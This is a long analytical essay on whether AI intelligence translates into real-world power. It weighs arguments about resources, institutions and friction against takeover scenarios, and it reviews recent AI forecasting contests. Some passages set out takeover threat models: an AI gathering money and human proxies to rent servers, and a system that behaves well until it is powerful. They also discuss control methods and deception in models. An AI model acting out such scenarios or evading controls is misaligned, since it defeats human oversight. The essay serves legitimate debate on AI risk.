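# Does Intelligence Bring Power? The Case That Physical Resources, Infrastructure and Institutions Limit AI, and the Replies

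## What the dispute is about

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence assume that a system far better than people at thinking would soon gain great power over the world. The case for an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against people's will, depends on this assumption, as do many predictions of explosive economic growth. Critics reply that outcomes also depend on energy, materials, factories, money, legal authority and trust, and that an AI begins with none of these. Defenders answer that a digital system can acquire what it lacks by earning money, hiring people and operating machines.

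Part of the disagreement comes from the word "intelligence". In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts being asked to define it and giving a common definition, the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The questioner replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel agrees that this follows and adds that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. But people who talk about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, don't mean a more extreme version of Trump.

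### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Patel's definition has a technical ancestor. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, and distilled them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote that idea as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and the sum runs over every environment a computer could in principle simulate. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so simpler environments count more.

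Stalin is much less of a problem for this measure, because every agent faces the same list of environments and a high score requires success in a great many of them. A dictator's career is success in one environment from one starting position, which is weak evidence about the total. Legg and Hutter noticed a similar problem in animal testing, where bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if success were measured by survival or number of offspring. The conversational version of the definition is still open to the Stalin objection, because people apply it by looking at who got what they wanted, which mixes a person's skill with their position.

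The other, narrower meaning of "intelligence" is skill at reasoning, learning and solving problems. Legg and Hutter's list of definitions includes one from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who calls intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". This definition allows that the ability may also have parts that are not computational. Patel observes that the most powerful people do not have the most intelligence in this narrower sense and guesses, without offering data, that extreme power may correlate even less with it than with height.

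If intelligence means success at getting what one wants, a more intelligent AI is more powerful by definition. An AI that is more intelligent than anyone in this sense achieves its goals better in every domain, including politics and war. But the definition doesn't establish whether a company could produce such an AI by training a model to write code. If intelligence instead means skill at reasoning, the claim that it brings power is empirical and might be false. Patel warns against using scores on coding and science tests to show that an AI is superior at reasoning, and then drawing conclusions that hold only under the broader definition.

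Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone. In an online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they define intelligence as the work of predicting what will happen and steering events towards a chosen outcome, and they warn readers not to think of "book smarts". A companion piece, *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, gives a more useful test. Saying that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is smarter than you at chess means that he can beat you while starting with fewer pieces. The larger the gap in skill, the more pieces he can give away.

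This version separates skill from resources. The dispute then becomes an answerable question about how large a material handicap superior thinking can overcome outside chess. Because the answer depends on evidence rather than on the definition, it is clearer to use "intelligence" only for the skill.

### Power and where it comes from

Power is the ability to change one's surroundings, including what other people do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define it in nearly the same way in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI as "normal technology", and they argue that power is the property that matters when judging AI's effects. They point out that modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge and tools.

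Actors also have unequal starting resources, meaning the money, property, machines, allies and legal standing they hold before a contest. The importance of these resources is easy to miss in chess, where both sides start with identical armies and a small difference in skill can decide the game. The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes this objection in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. Lee writes that in the real world, governments and large corporations already control the essential resources, and a rogue AI would start far behind them.

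Much of what powerful people hold is power that others have granted them. The essay *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* calls this "keyholder" power and compares it to filling the world with locks to which you are the key. A billionaire can move a fortune because a bank responds to the right password or signature. Most such locks belong to an institution, meaning a lasting set of rules and roles, such as a court, firm or army, that lets people act together. Patel explains Trump's power in these terms: hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives its president authority. (Patel thinks intelligence matters far more when one compares nations instead of individuals.)

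Finally, a digital system needs people, firms or machines as intermediaries to produce physical effects. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a future powerful AI that has no body but can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, in The New Atlantis, presents the same situation as faintly absurd, with a villain too frail to perform any physical action without a mechanical aid or an accomplice. This is less absurd than it looks, because heads of state also do very little with their own hands. However, they have a settled claim on other people's obedience, which an AI at present lacks.

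### What AI can do now, and what it runs on

At the end of 2026, the strongest public models work for days with little supervision. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, that model can direct more than a thousand subagents, AI workers that each do part of the job. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that one Anthropic engineer asked the model for a prototype operating system, and eight days later it had produced one that boots on a laptop. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, compared with 17.9% for the previous version.

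AI is further behind in physical work, though it has begun to do some. Fable 5.2 scores 64.9% on a benchmark in which models control a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for its predecessor. A Google DeepMind robotics model sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

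An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, but running it requires an industrial plant. The computation uses specialised chips that cost $25,000 to $40,000 each, Fortune (2026) reports, in racks so heavy that they stand on concrete slabs. Water carries away the heat, and giant cooling towers chill the water. A large site covers hundreds of acres or more and can draw a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and the rest is for buildings, electrical and cooling equipment, construction labour and land.

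People own the data centres that AI runs on, supply them with power, replace their failed parts and can switch them off. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" only for systems that could keep copying themselves, along with their machines and infrastructure, if all humans died. No system running in 2026 fits that description. Even so, the record power capacity for a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page.

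### The sceptical argument

Lee divides the case for catastrophe into three claims: that people will build superhuman AI, that it will gain great power over the physical world, and that nobody knows how to make it use that power well. The public mostly argues about the first claim, and AI researchers about the third. Lee rejects the second, but thinks people who dismiss the first are complacent and agrees that designers cannot reliably make AI models follow human values.

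The reasons for rejecting it are scattered across several writers. Put in order, they make this argument:

1. Large effects in the world need several inputs, such as materials, energy, labour, money, authority and time, as well as intelligence.
2. Intelligence is often not the scarce input.
3. An AI starts without the others.
4. It cannot get them quickly, or cannot get them without people noticing and stopping it.
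5. Therefore superior intelligence does not by itself give dominance.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama supplies the first two premises in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*. He argues that humans together already have more cognitive ability than ever before, and that the difficulty of making objects in the real world holds back economic growth. Economists would call that difficulty a bottleneck, the scarce input that limits total output however plentiful the other inputs are. Lee contributes mainly to the third and fourth premises. The physicists of the Manhattan Project were essential to the atomic bomb, but it also took a government to mobilise the resources for enriching uranium, and none of the physicists ended the war with significant political power.

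Hardly anyone disputes premise 1 as stated. In MIRI's 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky objects that the list counts the same thing several times. People say that success takes charisma as well as intelligence, he writes, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys". They say that intelligence is no match for a gun, though human intelligence produced guns, and they ask where an AI would get money, which humans invented. If intelligence produces the other inputs, it may be the scarce one, in which case premise 2 fails.

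This is hard to fault as an account of the human species, but it is less convincing about a newcomer, because early humans had no police, banks or rival engineers to contend with and took a very long time. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, which is otherwise sympathetic to Yudkowsky's position, argues that keyholder power did not exist until humans created it, and that seizing control may get harder as more of the world is put behind locks. It still predicts that a sufficiently superior intelligence could break through.

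In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky disputes premises 3 and 4. Karnofsky argues that companies will want to use AI everywhere because it makes money, so by the time of any conflict people may already have given AI systems a role in corporate decisions and control of robots and weapons. An AI without such a position could still earn money, recruit human allies and have them rent property and servers in their own names. Karnofsky admits that the details are speculative.

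AI systems might overwhelm their opponents by numbers, even without superior intelligence. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The sceptical argument concerns a single brilliant mind, so it does not fully address this possibility.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny premise 4 on other grounds. They expect the gap in ability to be so wide that a poor starting position would hardly matter, just as it hardly matters to Carlsen against a beginner. Lee replies that the beginner may also consult a chess computer, so the important question is whether the best AI can outwit humans advised by the second-best AI. An essay on the computer science blog Windows on Theory likewise predicts that humans will use every tool available to them. Karnofsky finds little comfort in this if the advising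 systems side with the attacker.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is modest because the words "by itself" limit what it claims. Patel accepts something very close to statement 5 but still expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways. Humans could lose most of their economic weight even if no single AI outthinks humanity.

### Three conclusions that people run together

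People who doubt that intelligence brings power may mean that AI cannot take over, that its effects will be slow, or that its effects will be small. Each claim needs different support.

The claim about takeover relies on premises 3 and 4, since it concerns what an AI can acquire against resistance. Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps, from capability to power and from power to loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, and they want people to block the first step by limiting the power that capable systems get. They say believers in superintelligence despair of blocking the first step and focus on the second, trying to ensure that a powerful AI will not act against human interests. On this account, human policy prevents takeover, which is a weaker assurance than takeover being impossible. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay also leaves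 out military AI, a large omission for the question of takeover.

The claim that change will be slow depends only on the first two premises. If factories, experiments and organisations set the pace, change will take time whether or not any AI is hostile. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to unfold over decades. But slow change does not rule out an eventual loss of control, and the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that a future dominated by AI need not arrive soon or suddenly.

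The claim that AI's effects will be small is the hardest to support, and the sceptics discussed here do not make it. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Fukuyama doubts forecasts of 10 to 20 percent annual growth but allows for huge productivity gains in the same essay. The numbered argument implies small effects only if the scarce inputs will stay scarce however much intelligence people and machines apply to producing them. Neither premise 1 nor premise 2 includes that assumption, and an input that is a bottleneck this year may be plentiful in twenty years.

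## The view that software people overrate intelligence

Sceptics often accuse people who build software of overrating intelligence. They argue that these people have spent their careers in an industry where a clever idea can reach a billion people without a new factory, and have come to expect the rest of the world to work the same way. Fukuyama says that intelligent people, like those in Silicon Valley, tend to overestimate how much intelligence matters in life. The sceptics' claim about what it takes to get things done has far better support than their explanation of why some people misjudge it.

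### Software and water pipes

Fukuyama's explanation starts with how software companies grow. The internet and social media needed servers and storage, but nobody had to manufacture a new and untested device. Adding a million users to a finished program costs little, so Google and Meta became giants quickly. A company that makes physical objects also gains from size, but the gains run out much sooner. Fukuyama therefore finds it remarkable that Tesla grew fast while making cars. After two decades of watching software companies grow, people treat that pattern as normal and expect AI to follow it.

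The pattern hides a lot of work that others had already done. A social network could spread at that speed because phone companies had laid the cables and manufacturers had sold people the devices. An AI that designs a better mousetrap, to use Fukuyama's example, still needs someone to make it. Making it means trying a version, watching it fail and changing the design, and Fukuyama doubts that any amount of intelligence can simulate its way past those trials. (The writer Kevin Kelly calls the opposite belief "thinkism", and Lee has a related argument about biology.)

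The best example in Fukuyama's October 2025 essay is drinking water. An engineer at a leading AI company had suggested in a talk that artificial general intelligence, a machine with human cognitive abilities, would soon be able to bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good municipal water system looks like, and that the difficulty lies with those who stand in the way of building one.

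Residents do not want to pay the higher charges. A cheaper design or a loan that spreads the cost over decades would help. But part of their reluctance is probably distrust, because people who have never had reliable water from the city have little reason to pay when the city promises it.

Unionised workers at the water authority fear that automation will take their jobs. A good negotiator, human or machine, might find a settlement that leaves them no worse off. Somebody then has to guarantee the settlement, and a guarantee is worth something only if whoever gives it has the authority to keep it.

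Business owners object to the disruption when workers tear up the streets. More intelligence would probably help most with this problem, since better surveys, routes and schedules would reduce the digging.

The finance minister has other priorities and cannot raise taxes. If AI made the country richer, the government would have more to spend. But choosing between pipes and schools would still be a political decision, and a cleverer adviser wouldn't have the authority to make it.

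In many poor countries, water mafias buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and threaten anyone who interferes. A plan for dealing with them needs police who will confront armed men and refuse their bribes.

Fukuyama goes too far when he concludes that a superintelligent machine might understand these problems but would have no way of overcoming them. Many cities do have clean water, and the politicians who got it had to bargain, persuade and build coalitions, which takes a good deal of thought. A machine that was better at this than any human aide would be very useful to a mayor. But it would still need a mayor whose office the union, the minister and the police recognise, and it cannot create that authority by being intelligent.

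The example is more relevant to growth, the subject of Fukuyama's essay, than to takeover. The machine in the story is a helpful adviser that needs everyone to agree, whereas a hostile system would not wait for agreement. The mafias control a vital resource without having won an election or designed a better water system, although they have guns and people to use them.

### Chess players and physicists

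Lee directly challenges the case for AI takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares repeatedly use chess as a comparison in their book, and Lee's review in Understanding AI argues that this is misleading, even apart from the fact that chess gives both sides equal armies. Both chess players can see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a computer to look many moves ahead. Generals know much less about the other side before a battle, and battles almost always develop in ways they did not plan for.

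Yudkowsky and Soares use chess at a handicap to explain what superior skill means. Handicap chess accounts for unequal armies but not for hidden information, which poker includes. The better poker player wins over many hands but can easily lose any one of them, and an AI that fails in its first attempt at power may not get another, because people would then know what it was trying to do.

Lee's wartime examples include Manhattan Project physicists such as Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, and Alan Turing, who worked at Bletchley Park, where British mathematicians deciphered Nazi communications. Lee believes these scientists were more intelligent than Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill and Harry Truman, who nevertheless had no trouble keeping control of the war effort. He sees the same pattern in Donald Trump and Joe Biden, neither of whom he considers an intellectual giant. He thinks traits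 such as Trump's wealth and fame matter at least as much as raw intelligence in reaching high office.

The scientists in the wartime case mostly wanted what their governments wanted, which was to beat Germany, so their failure to take power is weak evidence about whether they could have. Szilard is a partial exception. In July 1945 he circulated a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, and Truman used it anyway. This supports Lee's argument better than his own examples do, because Szilard had helped to create the weapon and wanted something different from the man who commanded it, but did not get it.

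The other problem, which is harder to answer, is that the comparison sets one kind of skill against another. Fermi was better at physics, but Roosevelt was almost certainly better at politics, and he was also president. A superintelligence would by definition be better than both men at nearly every mental task. The case does show that whoever controls the uranium plants gets most of the benefit from the physics, at least while the physicists cooperate.

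The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller reaches a similar view by a more general route. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Mueller's article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, calls AGI an illusion that distracts governments from existing digital problems. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024) sets out three fallacies that Mueller finds in the earlier version of the argument. They are believing that machines can have a general intelligence like ours, attributing human motives such as self-preservation to them, and assuming that superior calculating power would give a machine control of resources and institutions. The doubt about generality is harder to sustain now that a single model can write a prototype operating system and also control a simulated robot, but Mueller could be wrong about general intelligence and still be right about resources.

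### Other people

Adam Elkus's 2023 essay in The New Atlantis focuses on a different obstacle, the people a plan depends on. Elkus borrows "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used it to mean the many difficulties that arise when someone tries to act in the world. Reports turn out to be false, machines break down and people do what suits them.

The main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it largely alone and in secret, and sidelined most policy and military advisers. He needed his secret services to predict how Ukrainians would respond, recruit collaborators and stir up unrest to weaken Ukraine's government. Informants told spies what the spies wanted to hear, the spies did the same for senior officers, and the officers did the same for Putin. Nobody in the chain could safely contradict him. Elkus argues that Putin already had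 a state, an army and a reputation for cleverness, and still could not get accurate information from his subordinates.

Friction also affects benevolent plans. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American public health agencies, universities and charities had enormous combined expertise but failed to get much of the public to wear masks. Software that manages people meets friction too. Uber and Lyft drivers worked out how the companies' software set fares and colluded to trigger price surges. Elkus complains that in stories of AI takeover only the humans suffer from friction, while the machine meets no resistance from people despite depending on them for every physical act.

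This is a fair criticism of the stories, but it is weaker as a forecast because friction would hamper the defenders too. A public that would not wear masks on official advice might be just as hard to organise against a rogue AI. A system of many copies of one model might also suffer less than Putin did from flattering subordinates, though it would still rely on humans for anything the copies could not observe. Friction can also spoil a plan without removing the planner, as when Putin stayed in power after the invasion went wrong. Elkus concedes that none of these objections decisively refutes the takeover scenarios.

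The programmer Maciej Cegłowski had made some of the same points more cheerfully in *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk to web developers. He said that Stephen Hawking could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier by understanding cats, and that when Australia sent soldiers with machine guns against its emus in the 1930s, the emus scattered and won. But these examples describe single contests. Humans still decide where cats live and whether they breed, and they kept control of Australia after losing to the emus.

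In his better example, Cegłowski guessed that if Intel's best chip designers washed up on a desert island, it would be centuries before they could make a microchip again, because making chips takes a whole civilisation and its supply chains. The example vividly illustrates the resource claim, but an AI would be running in a data centre, connected to the civilisation that makes the chips.

### Knowledge and power in 1984

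The complaint about software people is older than the current AI industry. The political theorist Langdon Winner made it about personal computers in *Mythinformation in the high-tech era* (1984). He used "mythinformation" to mean an almost religious conviction that computers and easy access to electronic information would automatically produce a better world. One of his targets was *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They predicted that the wealth of nations, which had once depended on land, labour and capital, would come to depend on information, knowledge and intelligence.

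Winner found four assumptions behind such predictions: people are short of information, information is knowledge, knowledge is power, and wider access to information therefore spreads power more equally. He thought all four were faulty. Building more libraries does little for people who cannot read well, and the US Army was turning away recruits who could not follow its manuals. Knowledge can help people who already have something to use it on. A citrus farmer who knows that frost is coming can protect the crop, and a candidate who knows what voters think can run a better campaign. Without an orchard, a campaign or something similar, Winner wrote, knowledge may bring only "an enlightened impotence".

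Winner rejected the hope that cheap computers would make citizens a match for large organisations, arguing that a personal computer gives its owner no more power against the National Security Agency than a hang glider gives against the US Air Force. He expected the gains to go mainly to multinational companies, government bureaucracies, intelligence agencies and armed forces, and cited research by James Danziger and colleagues which found that powerful groups usually adapted computers to keep control. The essay became a chapter of Winner's 1986 book. In *The Whale and the Reactor*, a set of reading notes on the book, Norman (2011) judged Winner's predictions surprisingly accurate.

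Only part of this argument applies to AI. The point about libraries depends on the difference between having information and being able to use it, and intelligence is the ability to use it. Winner's objection to the second link therefore doesn't apply to a system that can read every manual and act on what it reads. His objection to the third link still does, since an AI that knows exactly what to do may lack the resources to do it, such as an orchard.

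Winner's hang glider comparison assumes a world in which everyone gets a computer and the large organisations get bigger ones, so the balance of power stays roughly where it was or tilts further towards them. If capable AI spreads in the same way, the likely winners are the firms and governments that already have the most, as Lee's wartime example also suggests. The comparison would not apply if one system were far ahead of anything its opponents could use.

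### Whether it is a bias

Cegłowski's talk draws a distinction that is useful for thinking about this accusation. Suppose people in robes come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. One can take the "inside view" and judge their arguments, or take the "outside view" and notice the robes. Cegłowski thought the arguments for superintelligence were poor, but he also thought that the believers' grandiosity, and the resemblance of their beliefs to a religion, were reasons for caution even if one could not answer their arguments.

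His opening story, however, is a good argument for the inside view. In 1945 someone working on the atomic bomb wondered whether the test might set fire to the atmosphere. The idea sounded mad, but the physicists at Los Alamos judged it by analysing the nuclear reaction, not by anyone's personality, and found a satisfactory margin of safety.

The evidence that software people are especially prone to overrating intelligence is thin. Fukuyama's examples are an old college friend, who made money at the edge of the technology world and greatly admires people he considers "very smart", and the engineer who gave the talk about water. Elkus observes that a frictionless intelligence would appeal to nerds because it suffers none of the indignities that they do. Cegłowski quotes Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, who told President Obama that many of the young people building AI were more comfortable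 with computers than with human beings and hoped that machines would sort out politics for them. This was only Ito's impression, though he was well placed to form it. None of these writers compares programmers with surgeons, mayors or builders. To test the claim properly, researchers would ask each group to estimate how much intelligence contributed to outcomes for which they already had a good measure of its contribution, and then see which group's estimates were too high.

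Some obvious cases do not fit this view. Cegłowski is a programmer, and Nick Bostrom, whose book he was attacking, is a philosopher. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that institutions set the pace of change, are computer scientists. Even Amodei, who writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power", immediately adds that it is unclear whether our social and political systems are mature enough to use it.

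The same beliefs also have rival explanations. The psychologist Steven Pinker traces prophecies of AI doom to general psychological biases, since disasters are easy to imagine and always find an audience. Biases that widespread would not be specific to programmers. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes a story that technology leaders promote, in which godlike AI is inevitable and only they can keep humanity safe from it. Promoting that story sounds more like salesmanship than naivety. Winner argued that mythinformation expressed the needs of the people who build, run and sell computer systems. Each of these accounts is plausible, and the critics have done little to show which is right.

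The same method works against the sceptics. In Mounk's interview *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama*, Fukuyama talks about building furniture, assembling computers and flying drones, and says these hobbies interest him most. He explains that intellectuals only produce words and can seldom tell what the words achieved, whereas he could see the result when he built beds for his children. An unkind opponent could say that a man who spends his free time at a workbench will overrate the difficulty of making things, and that a political scientist will blame politics for every water shortage. Politicians may likewise overrate the alliances and elections to which they owe their position. These explanations would not show that Fukuyama's argument about water is wrong.

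Bias does matter when the evidence is somebody's judgement. Lee begins his review by noting how many AI insiders think the technology could threaten humanity's existence, and quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go really badly. A reader who suspects that the whole industry has a blind spot can reasonably give that estimate less weight, however many insiders agree with it. But the suspicion is no reason to discount an argument the reader can check, such as one about whether an AI could obtain factories or allies. That depends on what suppliers, employees and police would do, regardless of who raises the question.

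The two sides disagree less about resources than the accusation suggests. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, naming intelligence and energy as the long-standing limits on human progress. Altman expects both to become abundant in the 2030s, and says that with them "(and good governance)" people could in theory have anything else. Fukuyama doubts that the energy and materials will be available. He also thinks governance is most of the problem, including the union, the finance minister and the armed men who sell the water.

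## The view that institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with Fukuyama that organisations and politics slow technology, but they think some of the delay is worth keeping. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that many of the rules and habits that delay AI's benefits also keep people in control of it. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to rise indefinitely, but deny that AI's power must rise too.

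Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, as they explained in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. Neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is therefore evidence for or against their view. Readers often mistake it for a prediction that AI will disappoint. Interest in the essay surged that year after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a cool reception, which the two found strange.

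### Keeping capability from becoming power

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a causal chain in which capability leads to power and power leads to loss of control. They would block the first step, partly because they doubt that alignment, the training of AI not to act against human interests, can make the model itself safe enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example is phishing, or fraud by email. An attacker might ask a model to gather public facts about an employee and then write them a persuasive message. Each request is harmless on its own, and the model lacks the context to distinguish a fraudster from a marketing department. Email filters, browser warnings and trained staff offer better protection, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such defences would also help against an AI with harmful aims of its own.

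They would control advanced AI with methods that engineers already use. Under "least privilege", a program gets only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop a system when it crosses a set threshold, and designers can make its actions reversible. They oppose requiring a human to approve every action, because they expect that the human would start approving actions without checking them, or that the firm would lose out to a less careful competitor.

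Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the same competition will strip away the other controls. They argue that a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be good business, and that organisations hand over important decisions only after a system has done well with minor ones. If someone tells a robot to get paperclips as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owners will switch it off long before they let it run a factory.

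This works for a system that fails openly, but a system that behaved well only until it had enough power to misbehave would pass all the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, thinks such controls will work only while AI is close to human level. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* compares the problem to espionage. The CIA no doubt has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry that some employees are Russian spies. The comparison is good if future AI systems have both hostile aims and the skill to hide them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that combination speculative,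 so the two sides mostly disagree about what kind of system people will need to control.

### People with AI against AI alone

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people using AI. They argue that tools and knowledge make humans powerful. If so, AI should be compared with people who have its help rather than with an unaided brain, and those people become more capable as AI improves.

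Narayanan and Kapoor admit that chess is an exception. A grandmaster working with a chess program can hardly do better than play the program's moves, so the human contributes nothing. Whether "people with AI" is a reassuring category depends on how many other tasks are like chess. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few, because most work doesn't reward very fast calculation the way chess does. Where speed does matter, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the parts that require it and people supervise the whole system.

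The AI Futures Project answers with a 2017 joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the standard arguments against superintelligence to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. It argues, for example, that size is hard to define and that a person standing on a train is larger than the train. The parody rebuts the objection that intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale, but it doesn't establish how often people who work with AI also control it.

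Narayanan and Kapoor made a prediction that helps to settle this question. They say AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They think this because world events involve a lot of chance that no forecaster can remove, and good human teams are already close to the limit of what can be forecast. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

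The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit on forecasting accuracy to be at the human level. It argues that someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, because the psychologist Philip Tetlock had not yet identified the "superforecasters" who did better. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 that the limit moves as data and training improve. They said they had meant that fast computation doesn't give AI the same decisive advantage in forecasting as in chess.

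### How the forecasting prediction stands

The forecasting site Metaculus runs the most direct test. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots answer the same questions separately, and the organisers combine each group's answers into a team forecast. Zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the humans won. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these scores:

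| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals won by a statistically significant margin in three of the first four tournaments, but their lead in each of the last two was too small to distinguish from luck. Metaculus reports that in the spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Those questions covered business, sport and science as well as geopolitics, so the contest was not exactly the one Narayanan and Kapoor described.

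AI has done better in a more open competition. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates he spent less than 150 hours on it. But the cup has a time horizon of only four months, and the humans who enter it are not necessarily the world's best.

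In a third, less direct comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the institute had to use a statistical adjustment to compare the two groups. Warren Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, calls for a contest with the same questions, start time and information for both sides. Hatch's company, Good Judgment, has a commercial interest in human superforecasters, but his request is sensible.

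The prediction still holds at the end of 2026, since nobody has shown AI beating trained teams by a meaningful margin. It looks less secure than it did in the middle of 2025, when the professionals had a clear lead. The two are now nearly equal, which could mean either that the bots have reached a ceiling or that they are on their way to overtaking the professionals.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, treats the question as a test case for superhuman skill in general. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he says he has thought about this prediction longer than any other of Narayanan and Kapoor's without finding a decisive refutation. He expects it to be clear in two years whether AI levels off near the best humans or keeps going. In a follow-up post, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he gives odds of about 70 to 30 that it keeps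 going.

By Alexander's own estimates, forecasting has modest room to improve. If a prediction market gives an event a 50% chance and the event then happens, he estimates that the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54% and 62%. The figure depends on whether the remaining gains resemble past improvements in forecasting or the gap between humans and machines in chess. He calls the method rough. If the figures are about right, Narayanan and Kapoor could lose the bet and still be correct that chance limits how much greater intelligence can improve forecasts.

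They look less right about speed, which they say matters little in most areas. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI firm Preseen, identifies speed and capacity as AI's main advantage. A model can do research in half an hour that would take the forecaster a week, and Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Equal accuracy at that price is a large practical advantage, though it doesn't refute the prediction.

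Ordinary forecasting questions also don't test conditional forecasting, which matters for gaining power because anyone with a plan needs to know what would follow from each possible move. A conditional forecast might estimate how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before he wrote, and they did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

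### What slows each stage

In the economic half of their argument, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages between a laboratory result and a changed society. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises.

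Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that even invention is slower than it looks, because researchers crowd around popular ideas. For decades, AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas are less likely to break through in fields that publish more papers. But Narayanan and Kapoor would expect slow effects however much progress in methods sped up, because the stages after invention have their own limits.

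Innovation is slow where mistakes have serious consequences and developers cannot simulate the task. The medical software company Epic, for example, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could draw on a diagnosis the doctor had already made. Firms also depend on tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down, so developers may have to learn it again in each industry or even each company.

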